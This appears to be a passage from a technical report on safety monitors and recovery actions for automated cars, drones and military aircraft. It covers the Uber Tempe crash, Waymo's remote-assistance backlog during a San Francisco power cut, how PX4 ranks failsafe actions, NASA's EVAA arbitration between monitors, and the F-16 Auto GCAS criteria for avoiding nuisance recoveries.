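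The timings come from the text that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four supplements adopted by June 2025, none of which appears to change the timings. It also lists a supplement due for a vote in March 2027, which includes changes for systems that drivers can activate in several territories. Anyone using the regulation for an approval should check the latest consolidated text.

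UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The new regulation is number 185. Under draft guidance on these rules, published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some systems may transfer control to a "fallback user" when a police officer or other road-safety agent gives instructions. Manufacturers may also use remote staff or let the agent drive. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the user should not be responsible while the automation is driving, and that the fallback user's role must be clear.

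### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
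| 3.9 s | The car comes out of a curve, 74 m from the point of impact |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before impact, before the alert sounded. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before impact, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

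Uber had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for these would also have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, so she could use that time only if she had noticed the danger herself.

After that one second, the car still did not brake hard, because the software applied its maximum permitted braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

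An earlier alert would probably not have been enough. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds, but the collision was only 1.2 seconds away when the suppression began. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph if it had instead braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from that moment and the brakes had taken hold instantly. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been at least 30 mph.

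The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To stop before the point of impact, she would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. That is shorter than the average urgent takeover time in the meta-analysis. However, an operator already watching the road should respond faster than a distracted participant, and even late braking would have reduced the impact.

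The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of effective measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company required operators to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but it made inadequate use of its tools for checking on them.

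A designer could have foreseen that the operator, who was one layer of protection, might become distracted. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's system switched on.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation from remote staff, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

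According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during a power cut. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. The cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

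Remote staff usually deal with unrelated problems that arise at different times. But a power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at once, much as the strong wind affected every drone in Melbourne. Some Waymo cars were also blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that remote assistance that treats each car separately may struggle with this, because staff may have to move one car before they can help another.

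At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so this example of how such a backlog develops uses invented numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and eight remote operators, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On a normal day each car sends a request about every two hours, or 500 an hour across the fleet. The operators can answer 960 an hour, so they are busy about half the time. If the requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas predict that about 7% will have to wait and that the average delay across all requests will be less than a second.

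Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask a question after every 10 minutes of driving. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $c$ the number of operators, $s$ the time to answer a question and $T$ the driving time between questions. If the operators cannot keep up, the average wait eventually approaches

$$W \approx \frac{Ns}{c} - T - s$$

The first term is the time the operators need to answer one question from every car. With $s$ at half a minute, it is $1{,}000 \times 0.5 / 8 = 62.5$ minutes. In that time, a car would drive for 10 minutes, spend half a minute receiving an answer and wait for 52 minutes, on average. At any moment, about 160 cars would be driving, eight would be receiving an answer and 832 would be waiting.

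The company has eight operators but would need about 48 just to match the demand, and more to keep waits short. With eight, each car would have to send questions less than once an hour. Halving the time operators spend on each question would help, but the average wait would still be about 21 minutes.

Waymo chose to have its cars ask fewer questions. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment out of caution, and was now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also described a system for prioritising urgent problems. Asking fewer questions reduces waiting, but the cars then have to make more of these decisions correctly without help. Approval prompts for software agents involve a similar trade-off.

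A car waiting for an answer from remote assistance should wait somewhere safe. A 10-second stop before a dark intersection may cause little trouble, but a 50-minute stop there can block an ambulance. A remote-assistance design therefore needs a time limit after which the car does something else, such as pulling over while it still has room. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over so it could return them to depots in groups.

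### The pilot behind a learning autopilot

Designers can anticipate only some of the ways a complex system may fail. A human pilot may recognise a problem that no monitor was built to detect and find a response that nobody programmed. In the learning-autopilot example by Nagarajan and colleagues, the automatic recovery controller acts first and the pilot is a second layer of protection. Their paper also describes an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, in which a safety pilot stood by while a neural network learned how the real aircraft differed from its design model.

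This order suits the pilot's abilities. The automatic recovery controller handles failures that require a response within a second or two, while the pilot handles slower failures and any that the first layer misses. The F-16's ground-collision system reverses these roles.

The usual objection to returning control is that pilots are least prepared at the moment they are most needed. Pilots take over less often as automation improves, so they get less practice. They may have stopped paying close attention, and they are left with the failures that the automatic protection could not handle. A learning autopilot may also have changed its behaviour since the pilot last flew with it. The driving studies support the point about practice, since people took over about a second faster the second time, but a real failure may well be the first time a driver has to take over.

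The effect on risk depends on how closely the pilot's failures are related to those of the automatic recovery. Suppose the automatic recovery fails once in every 1,000 times the aircraft needs it, and a pilot facing an ordinary failure makes a fatal mistake once in 10. If these failures were unrelated, both would occur together once in 10,000 times. But the pilot takes over only after the automatic recovery has failed, with less time left and perhaps with the same faulty instruments. If the pilot then fails half the time, both fail once in 2,000 times. The pilot still halves the risk in this example, but assuming unrelated failures in a safety case would understate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

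The pilot's usefulness as a backup also varies during the flight. If an autopilot puts an aircraft into a 10 m/s descent at 1,000 m, the pilot has 100 seconds before it reaches the ground. At 30 m, the pilot has only three. A designer might therefore rely on the pilot in cruise but need another automatic layer, or a ban on using the autopilot, close to the ground.

### Evidence that an operator can take over

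A safety case needs measurements of whether operators are available and attentive during ordinary work, including late in a shift and after many trips without a problem. It should also state what the system does when those measurements show that nobody is ready. A job description or an instruction to stay alert does not show that someone will be ready. Uber's operator had the same basic role as a safety pilot, and the company's written procedures covered her duties.

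The developer then has to compare the time available with the slowest responses, not the average. The drone in the earlier examples travels 12 m in each extra second. The tests should involve the kinds of people who will do the job, busy with activities that the rules allow, and should include unexpected takeovers. The developer must count every missing response as a failure. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected had only about 20 participants. If one driver in 20 never responds, a test with 20 drivers has a 36% chance of missing the problem.

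As the Melbourne drone show illustrates, operators also need information and controls they understand. Tests should therefore check whether operators identify the problem correctly and whether their response makes the situation safer, as well as how quickly they act.

For remote operators, the evidence must cover the communications link and the number of staff. A remote pilot cannot help if the command link fails, so the NASA drone's monitor proposes a return or a landing at a designated site. A company with a large fleet should simulate an event that affects every machine in an area, using operators' measured response times, and show where the machines would wait and for how long.

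The developer should repeat every handover test with nobody responding. If the machine reaches an acceptable safe state each time, a slow operator may cause only a delay or an interrupted trip. If it fails to do so in any test, the operator is the only remaining protection in that situation, and the developer has to show in the safety case that a person can respond as reliably as the hazard requires.

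## Ranking the actions and choosing one

A drone that loses contact with its operator could hover, fly home, land where it is or stop its motors. More than one of these may be possible, so the designer has to rank them and give the monitor a rule for choosing.

### The list in PX4

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the drone autopilot's recovery actions in increasing order of intervention severity, which is how much of the drone's function an action takes away.

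| Action | What the drone does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sends a message and flies on | Nothing |
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it is an aeroplane | Progress |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | The rest of the mission |
| Land | Lands, usually where it is | The mission and the choice of landing place |
| Disarm | Stops its motors immediately | Powered flight |
| Flight termination | Turns off all controllers and sets every output to a preset value | Controlled flight, with no way to restore it in the air |

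The severity of an intervention is separate from the severity of the hazard. A collision with a piloted aircraft would be far worse than a late delivery, but a drone may be able to avoid the collision by hovering for ten seconds.

The operator chooses an action for each kind of fault, such as returning if the remote control signal is lost and landing if the link to the ground station is lost. If both are lost, PX4 takes the more severe action, so the drone lands.

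For most faults, the drone first holds for a set number of seconds. During this pause the operator can override the coming action by switching to another flight mode, but moving the control sticks has no effect. The pause serves the same purpose as the 10-second wait in the UN's rules for automated lane keeping. The pause helps only if the drone can hold safely, which the Melbourne drones could not. The operator can set it to zero where holding would give no protection.

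Some faults also make the chosen action impossible. Suppose a multicopter on an automatic mission loses satellite positioning. Return mode needs a valid global position and a known home position. Without them, PX4 tries to land, which requires only an estimate of position relative to a local reference point. If the drone lacks that too, it descends without controlling where it comes down. This fallback works because each step needs less information than the one before, but none takes account of what is on the ground.

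After an operator overrides an action, the fault that triggered it may remain. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the operator can retake control from a low-battery action by changing the flight mode. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the protection then does not trigger again unless the operator has set up a second layer. A safer design lets the operator cancel the mild action but keeps the more severe one available.

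### An inner and an outer boundary

An ordinary PX4 geofence triggers its action only after the drone has crossed the fence. If the action is to hold position, the drone stops on the wrong side. If the action is flight termination, a brief navigation error can destroy the drone.

The development version of PX4 lets the operator add a "contingency geofence" inside the main geofence, which is then called the "emergency geofence". The drone can hold, return or land when it reaches the inner boundary. If it still reaches the outer one, it takes a more severe action, typically flight termination, even if the operator overrode the first action and is flying the drone by hand.

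The names come from SORA, the method for assessing the risk of a drone operation. In its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, divides the area of a flight into zones that call for different responses.

| Zone | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal | Standard procedures |
| Contingency volume around it | Abnormal, but nobody is in immediate danger | Contingency procedures to bring the drone back |
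| Beyond the contingency volume | Loss of control | Emergency procedures, so that the flight ends within a buffer area on the ground |

UK CAA's *Working out your operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* gives British operators the same zones, with slightly different names.

The boundaries set the latest point for each response. If a drone loses propulsion in the middle of the flight geography, no contingency procedure could recover it, so the crew may start an emergency procedure at once. JARUS counts an unplanned flight termination as a loss of control, even if it happens inside the permitted volume and hurts nobody. The riskier the operation, the lower the rate of such losses SORA allows. This gives operators a regulatory reason, as well as a financial one, to rank termination last.

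In slides from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, contingency procedures include returning home, taking manual control and landing at a predetermined site. Emergency procedures include landing as soon as possible. Landing can therefore belong to either level, depending on whether the site was chosen in advance.

PX4 does not check that the inner action is the milder one or that the gap between the boundaries is wide enough. For a multicopter, the gap should be at least the stopping distance (18 m for the drone in the earlier examples) plus an allowance for delays and wind. An aeroplane told to hold will circle the point where it crossed the inner boundary, so the gap must be at least the radius of that circle. This is 160 m for the aeroplane described earlier, whose circle is 320 m across.

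The inner boundary is off by default, and the altitude limit has no inner boundary. PX4 also disables flight termination until the operator clears a separate safety setting. If the operator selects termination at the outer boundary but overlooks this setting, the drone will not shut down when it crosses that boundary.

### Choosing the least restrictive permitted action

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor assesses the risk, looks up which actions are permitted at that risk level, and takes the least restrictive one.

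The monitor first rates the risk as safe, warning or danger by comparing the distance between the robot and the nearest person with two thresholds. Other readings can raise this rating but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive contact force raises it to at least danger, and an emergency signal always raises it to emergency. The table shows the permitted actions.

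| Risk | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

Rashid numbers the actions from 0 for continuing to 3 for an emergency stop. If $\sigma(a)$ is the number for action $a$, $P(r)$ is the set of actions permitted at risk $r$, and $a^*$ is the monitor's choice, the main theorem is

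$$\sigma(a^*) \le \sigma(a) \quad \text{for every } a \in P(r)$$

Other theorems establish that the chosen action is always permitted and that the robot continues unrestricted only when the monitor rates the risk as safe. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The proofs therefore apply to the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that it matches a verified design.

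The mathematics is simple because each of the four risk levels leads to one fixed action. The proof is useful because it covers every possible input, including combinations a tester might not think of. The monitor responded as expected in seven example scenarios. In one of them, a robot at a safe distance made a protective stop because the contact force was too high.

The theorems hold for any thresholds, including bad ones. If an engineer set the stopping distance to a centimetre, the monitor would still provably choose the least restrictive permitted action, but the robot could hit someone before it stopped. Rashid leaves whoever builds the robot to choose and validate the thresholds, and has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors. The monitor also evaluates each set of readings separately, so a person standing near a threshold distance could make the robot alternate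 between two actions.

The proof also cannot show that an action is missing. If the arm has pinned someone, backing away would be better than stopping, but that is not one of the four actions.

### Why the two rules usually agree

PX4 takes the most severe of the triggered actions, and Rashid's monitor takes the least restrictive of the permitted ones. In many cases the two rules lead to the same action, although they sound like opposites.

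Suppose several hazards are present, and hazard $i$ requires an action of at least severity $s_i$. Anything more severe is also acceptable. The actions that are acceptable for all the hazards at once are then

$$P = \{a : \sigma(a) \ge \max_i s_i\}$$

The least restrictive action in this set has severity $\max_i s_i$, the most severe of the individual requirements. In the PX4 example, losing remote control requires at least a return and losing the ground link requires at least a landing, so landing is the mildest action that satisfies both. Rashid's monitor similarly raises the risk to the level of the worst reading before choosing an action.

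The agreement holds only if an action more severe than necessary is still safe. Rashid's table is based on that assumption, since it permits an emergency stop at every level of risk. The assumption is often reasonable for a robot arm that people can walk away from, but it fails for a drone above a crowd, which cannot safely land, disarm or terminate its flight and has only the milder actions left.

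If the same drone has lost its remote control, it must at least return. If its battery is also too low for the trip home, it must at least land. No action on the list now satisfies all three requirements. A monitor with no data about the crowd will choose the most severe triggered action and land the drone on the crowd. The drone needs another option, such as flying to the nearest clear site. PX4 lets operators store such alternative destinations, called rally points.

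### When monitors disagree

A machine may have one monitor for terrain, another for other aircraft and a third for the geofence, each triggering a different recovery. F3269's switch can pass on commands from only one source at a time, so it needs a single, unambiguous selection. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the working group decided that the safety monitor should resolve any conflict before it instructs the switch. The standard requires a clear priority logic but does not prescribe one, and Nagarajan and colleagues ask researchers to study the problem further.

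The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 advised designers with several recovery controllers to rank the actions by the state of the aircraft, their relative outcomes and how long each takes to recover the aircraft. The 2021 edition dropped this advice from its opening section, but it does say that separate runtime assurance systems on one aircraft must not compete to control the same output.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) has a working method for settling such conflicts. It uses several monitors because, as its lead researcher Mark Skoog explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), a single monitor that covered every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to guard. Separate monitors are simpler to verify, but they may conflict, as when one calls for a turn away from an aircraft and another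 calls for a turn away from the rocks on the opposite side.

Each EVAA monitor calculates the consequence of not being given control. A component called the "moral compass" then gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. A separate set of "rules of behavior" supplies the weights for these consequences. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the basic order of priority as human safety, then property, then the mission. In some circumstances the software may sacrifice the drone to avoid a piloted aircraft.

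EVAA ranks hazards by what would happen if the aircraft ignored each one, while PX4 ranks responses by how drastic they are. EVAA's method is more relevant when two responses conflict, because it concerns the harm itself. Used alone, though, it can miss a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards. Suppose another aircraft is approaching from ahead and there is a hill on the right. A right turn would avoid the other aircraft but hit the hill, while a climbing left turn would avoid both. Giving control to the monitor for other aircraft is enough only if that monitor chooses the left turn. It would be safer to look first for a manoeuvre that every monitor accepts, and to weigh the consequences only if there is none.

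The weights also have to account for probability. A designer must decide how unlikely a collision with a piloted aircraft must be before avoiding a near-certain crash into the ground takes priority. Skoog leaves the weights to the regulator or whoever else has authority over the flight, and they can change with location. A drone might follow one set of rules over open country and another over a city. Those rules need the same protection against errors as the monitor's code, since a wrong weight could give control to the wrong monitor.

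In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog add a second switch so that the safety monitors still work after an emergency has begun. This could let a drone making a forced landing avoid another aircraft on the way down.

In the Aviation Week interview, Skoog says the latest version used the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. Sharing the code leaves less to verify, but one mistake in it could disable several monitors at once, and a rule for choosing between the monitors would not help in that case.

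The evidence for EVAA comes mainly from simulators, because the pandemic interrupted the planned flight tests. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the software resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards, including some too complex for a human to handle. The simulations support the software's logic for choosing an action, but flight tests would also show whether real sensors give the monitors good enough information to calculate the consequences.

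### Where a fixed order fails

A single ranking of the actions combines several properties that do not always increase together. One action may remove more of the machine's function than another but cause less harm, or be easier to reverse but slower.

PX4, for example, ranks termination as more severe than disarming because termination shuts down every controller. But termination can open a parachute, while disarming stops the motors and lets a multicopter fall, so termination may be much safer for people below. Autopilots can also use the same word for different actions. ArduPilot uses "terminate" for a battery action that disarms the motors, and describes it as dangerous and best avoided in most cases. A ranking copied from one autopilot to another could therefore be wrong even though the names match.

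Reversibility is another part of severity that depends on the situation. PX4's kill switch stops all the motors, and the operator can restart them by reversing the switch within five seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falls about 120 m in that time, so from most working heights it would hit the ground before the five seconds were up. If the drone is already on the ground, stopping the motors does almost no harm.

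Landing is milder than termination, but it can be worse near a crowd. Suppose a drone 60 m up has lost its position estimate in a 5 m/s wind and drifts with the wind as it descends. Its parachute lowers it at 5 m/s.

| Action | Time to reach the ground | Distance drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Descend under power at 1.5 m/s | 40 s | 200 m |
| Terminate and open a parachute | 12 s | 60 m |
| Stop the motors without a parachute | 3.5 s | 18 m |

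Stopping the motors is the worst choice if the crowd is 18 m downwind, but if the crowd is 200 m downwind and the ground before it is empty, only the gentlest descent would carry the drone far enough to reach anyone. The development version of PX4 lets operators of drones with parachutes choose termination instead of a powered descent after a loss of position. That fixed choice is better for some drones, but the monitor still has no information about where the people are.

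The right order can also change with height. Some drones take off vertically like a multicopter and then fly on wings. If one can no longer fly on its wings, PX4 can switch it to its rotors, but a long descent on rotors can drain the battery and cause a crash, so PX4 sets a maximum height for the switch. For a car, the right order can depend on what is around it, as in the San Francisco pullover.

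Handover has no fixed place in the order. When actions are ranked from least to most severe, it comes just after a warning, because it takes away little of the machine's function and a person may be able to continue the mission. But handover is slow. The drone in the earlier examples needs 84 m for a handover, so this action can come first when there are 200 m to spare, but not when there are only 30 m.

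The rank of returning control to an operator also depends on who is flying. If a PX4 multicopter loses its position estimate while a pilot is flying it by hand, the autopilot stops holding position but keeps controlling the height if it can, and the pilot does the rest. On an automatic mission, the same fault leads to a return, a landing or an uncontrolled descent, because there may be nobody ready to take over.

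Designers don't have to give handover a fixed place in the ranking if the system offers it during another action, as PX4 does during its hold. If the operator is slow to respond, the delay then takes up time without moving the vehicle farther along its route.

### A selection procedure

Because the order depends on the situation, the monitor should check which actions are usable before it compares their severity.

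1. Discard every action that cannot finish in time, counting the worst delay and the weakest performance the designer allows for.
2. Discard every action that would be unsafe in the present situation, including any that leaves the original danger in place.
3. Choose the least restrictive action that remains.

In symbols, let $r_a(x)$ be the room that action $a$ needs in state $x$, measured in distance, time or battery charge, and let $R_a(x)$ be the room available. The monitor chooses

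$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in P(x)} \sigma(a), \qquad P(x) = \{a : r_a(x) \le R_a(x) \text{ and } a \text{ is safe in } x\}$$

These steps use the same considerations as ASTM's 2017 advice, but they treat time and safety as conditions that every action must meet. A monitor that instead added up scores for speed, safety and convenience could choose an action that is very convenient but finishes too late.

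Suppose the drone from the earlier examples is flying over people at 12 m/s, 30 m from its boundary, when its primary controller crashes. The battery will last four minutes, home is six minutes away, and a clear landing site is two minutes away. The table lists the actions from mildest to most severe.

| Action | Can it finish in time? | Is it safe here? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | No, the drone flies on | – |
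| Hand over control | No, it needs 84 m | – |
| Hold | Yes, it needs 24 m | Yes, for a limited time |
| Return home | No, the battery is too low | – |
| Fly to the clear site | Yes, in two minutes | Yes |
| Land here | Yes | No, there are people below |
| Terminate the flight | Yes | No, there are people below |

The monitor chooses to hold. It should then repeat the procedure, because holding changes which actions are possible. Once the drone is hovering, it is no longer approaching the boundary, so the monitor can now prompt the operator to take control. But the battery is still draining. If the designer wants the drone to reach the clear site with 30 seconds of charge to spare, it can hold for no more than 90 seconds. If nobody has taken over by then, it must leave for the clear site.

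The least restrictive action at one moment can use up the time needed for a better action later. If a monitor keeps a drone hovering over people until the battery is nearly empty, the only action left is to land on them. For every temporary action, the designer should specify the action that follows it and the latest moment to start that action. The PX4 autopilot can apply a version of this rule by starting the return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, so a distant drone turns back with more charge left than a nearby one.

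The first step also needs a rule for missing information. If the monitor cannot determine whether an action will finish in time, it should not treat the action as if it will. For example, PX4's distance-based return never triggers without an estimate of the remaining flight time, and the operator gets no warning. The estimate can be missing because nobody entered the battery's capacity. A fixed battery threshold still provides some protection, but it does not account for the distance home.

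Sometimes no action passes both checks, which means that the state is outside the system's coverage. The monitor needs an instruction for this case, even if the designer has tried to close such gaps. The designer should compare the actions numerically, as in a risk calculation, and choose in advance the one likely to cause the least harm, rather than defaulting to the most severe one.

Engineers can thoroughly check the logic that chooses an action. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the drone's own failsafe code in a web browser, so a designer can combine faults and settings and see which action results. In the seven-action example, each action has two yes-or-no checks, which gives 16,384 combinations of answers. A computer can test them all, or a proof like Rashid's can cover them. Showing that the answers are right is much harder, because the monitor has to determine how much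 charge is left, how strong the wind is and whether anyone is standing below.

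## False interventions and giving control back to the autonomy

A safety monitor makes a missed detection when it fails to act on a dangerous error, and a false intervention when it triggers a recovery action although there is no danger. Moving the trigger threshold usually reduces one but increases the other. If the drone in the earlier examples braked 40 m from its boundary instead of 24 m, the monitor would have more room for errors in wind and speed, but it would also interrupt many flights that would not have crossed the boundary.

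Statisticians call a false intervention a Type I error and a missed detection a Type II error, but the labels are easy to mix up. One sentence in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues appears to label a missed detection Type I, while the table after it labels it Type II. The table uses the usual convention, which starts by assuming that no collision is imminent. Starting from the assumption that the system is in danger would swap the labels, so a safety case should use the plain names "false intervention" and "missed detection".

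### How reluctant the monitor should be

The acceptable rate of each kind of mistake depends on its consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare a fighter aircraft with a lift. Lift doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, whereas doors that reopen for no reason delay passengers by a few seconds, and passengers can usually take the stairs instead. In a fighter, an unnecessary recovery can ruin the mission.

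A false intervention costs most when nobody can undo the recovery action. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone whose only recovery action was to stop its rotors and open a parachute. They gave the monitor a penalty of 1 if the drone left its permitted volume and a smaller penalty, $\alpha$, for opening the parachute. Suppose the drone will leave the volume with probability $p$ unless the parachute opens now, and that opening it will certainly keep the drone inside. Carrying on then costs $p$ on average, so the monitor should open the parachute when

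$$p > \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 10% risk of leaving is enough to deploy the parachute. This simple rule assumes that the monitor must deploy it now or not at all. If the parachute would still work a second later, the monitor can wait for more information with no disadvantage.

In simulation, wind pushed the unprotected drone out of its permitted volume on about a quarter of flights. One monitor opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. Another used a learned rule based on the drone's distance from the edge, its velocity and the wind, and was consistently better at balancing the need to keep the drone inside against the need to avoid opening the parachute. A drone flying along the edge 5 m away may be in less danger than one flying straight at it from 15 m, but a distance threshold ignores the direction of flight. Lazarus and colleagues limited the learned rule to a weighted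 sum so that engineers could verify it, but they tested it on only one simple simulated mission.

Even a small error rate matters when a monitor checks many times. At ten checks a second, a drone's half-hour flight includes 18,000 checks. If one sensor reading in 1,000 is wrong enough to trigger a recovery, there will be about 18 false interventions per flight. Requiring three bad readings in a row would reduce this to about one in every 55,000 flights, provided the errors are independent. But a dirty lens or a reflection can spoil many readings in a row. The two extra readings also take 0.2 seconds, so the trigger distance for a drone flying at 12 m/s must grow by 2.4 m. Without that extra distance, the delay leaves less time for recovery, as Uber's one-second suppression of braking did.

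### Why Auto GCAS puts preventing collisions last

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had to satisfy pilots who could turn it off. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g) until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

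Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that so many warnings were unnecessary that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or switched the systems off.

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the US Air Force's definitions.

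1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** The pilot must be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

More detailed requirements follow from this order. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, and the system does not start one during a landing or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it started a recovery with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

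Ranking collision prevention last makes sense for a collision avoidance system that pilots can switch off. Suppose a sensitive version would prevent 98% of crashes if left on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off for half of the flights on which they would need it. It would then prevent only 49%. A less sensitive version that prevents 90% and stays on would save far more pilots. The 98% is the share of past crashes that the real system's designers aimed to prevent, and the other figures are invented.

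The order is less suitable for a drone that has nobody on board and can recover with little disruption, for example by hovering. Even then, an operator tired of interruptions may widen the limits or disable the monitor.

### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid annoying pilots, the developers had to find out when a pilot would consider a recovery premature. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the anxiety rating helped identify runs on which a pilot had started the recovery earlier or later than intended.

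The researchers measured timing as "time available", meaning how long a recovery can be delayed before it would scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. According to Aviation Today (2018), a recovery that starts with less time than that counts as nuisance-free because an alert pilot would already have acted. "Nuisance" is therefore broader than "false intervention" because it includes recoveries from a real danger that start too early.

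Earlier efforts used height above the ground as the measure. Time works better because the height that a recovery needs varies so much. For example, the pull-up of an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s can be treated as part of a circle. In a pull-up at $n$ times the force of gravity, the circle's radius is roughly $v^2/g(n-1)$, and the aircraft loses about 29% of that radius in height before it levels out.

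| | Pull-up at 5 g | Pull-up at 2.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost in the pull-up | 300 m | 800 m |
| Height lost in the 1.5 s before it | 210 m | 210 m |
| Greatest height for a nuisance-free start | 510 m | 1,010 m |

The same 1.5 seconds might suit both aircraft, although no single height would. Lyons and colleagues say that the time in the criterion stays the same for all aircraft because the manoeuvre accounts for differences in performance. However, the study's participants were expecting each dive, so a designer of a system for airliners would have reason to repeat the study with airline pilots.

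Lyons and colleagues call the 1.5 seconds a "nuisance budget", and every safety margin has to fit within it. In the 45-degree dive, a 30 m allowance for errors in the terrain map uses about 0.2 seconds. In a shallow descent of 15 m/s, the same allowance uses 2 seconds, more than the whole budget. This helps explain why Auto GCAS needs accurate terrain data and has two settings. The normal setting keeps adequate buffers for most flying, while the minimum setting reduces them for low-level flight and gives less protection.

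A recovery can also annoy a pilot by being too gentle, because the pilot may feel able to wait longer and then pull harder. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, therefore call a recovery nuisance-free only if at least one control reaches its maximum and the aircraft comes exactly as close to the ground as the buffer allows. A safety filter that tightens gradually would fail this test, though passengers in a car might prefer it.

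Altunkaya and Özkol designed a filter that adapts to speed, pitch and bank so that it acts late and hard. In simulation, it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives without a nuisance activation. Because every run began with a dive, the results are better evidence of the filter's timing than of how it would behave during hours of ordinary low flying.

### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because of its ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also liked the familiar manoeuvre and two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The arrows let a pilot act first and avoid the intervention.

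Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. This warning is often repeated, but it is one pilot's prediction rather than a measured effect. It is consistent with what Huffman and colleagues reported about the older warning systems, though those produced many false alarms rather than one.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them might fly more aggressively, using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can get. The system's design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

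### Rescues since 2014

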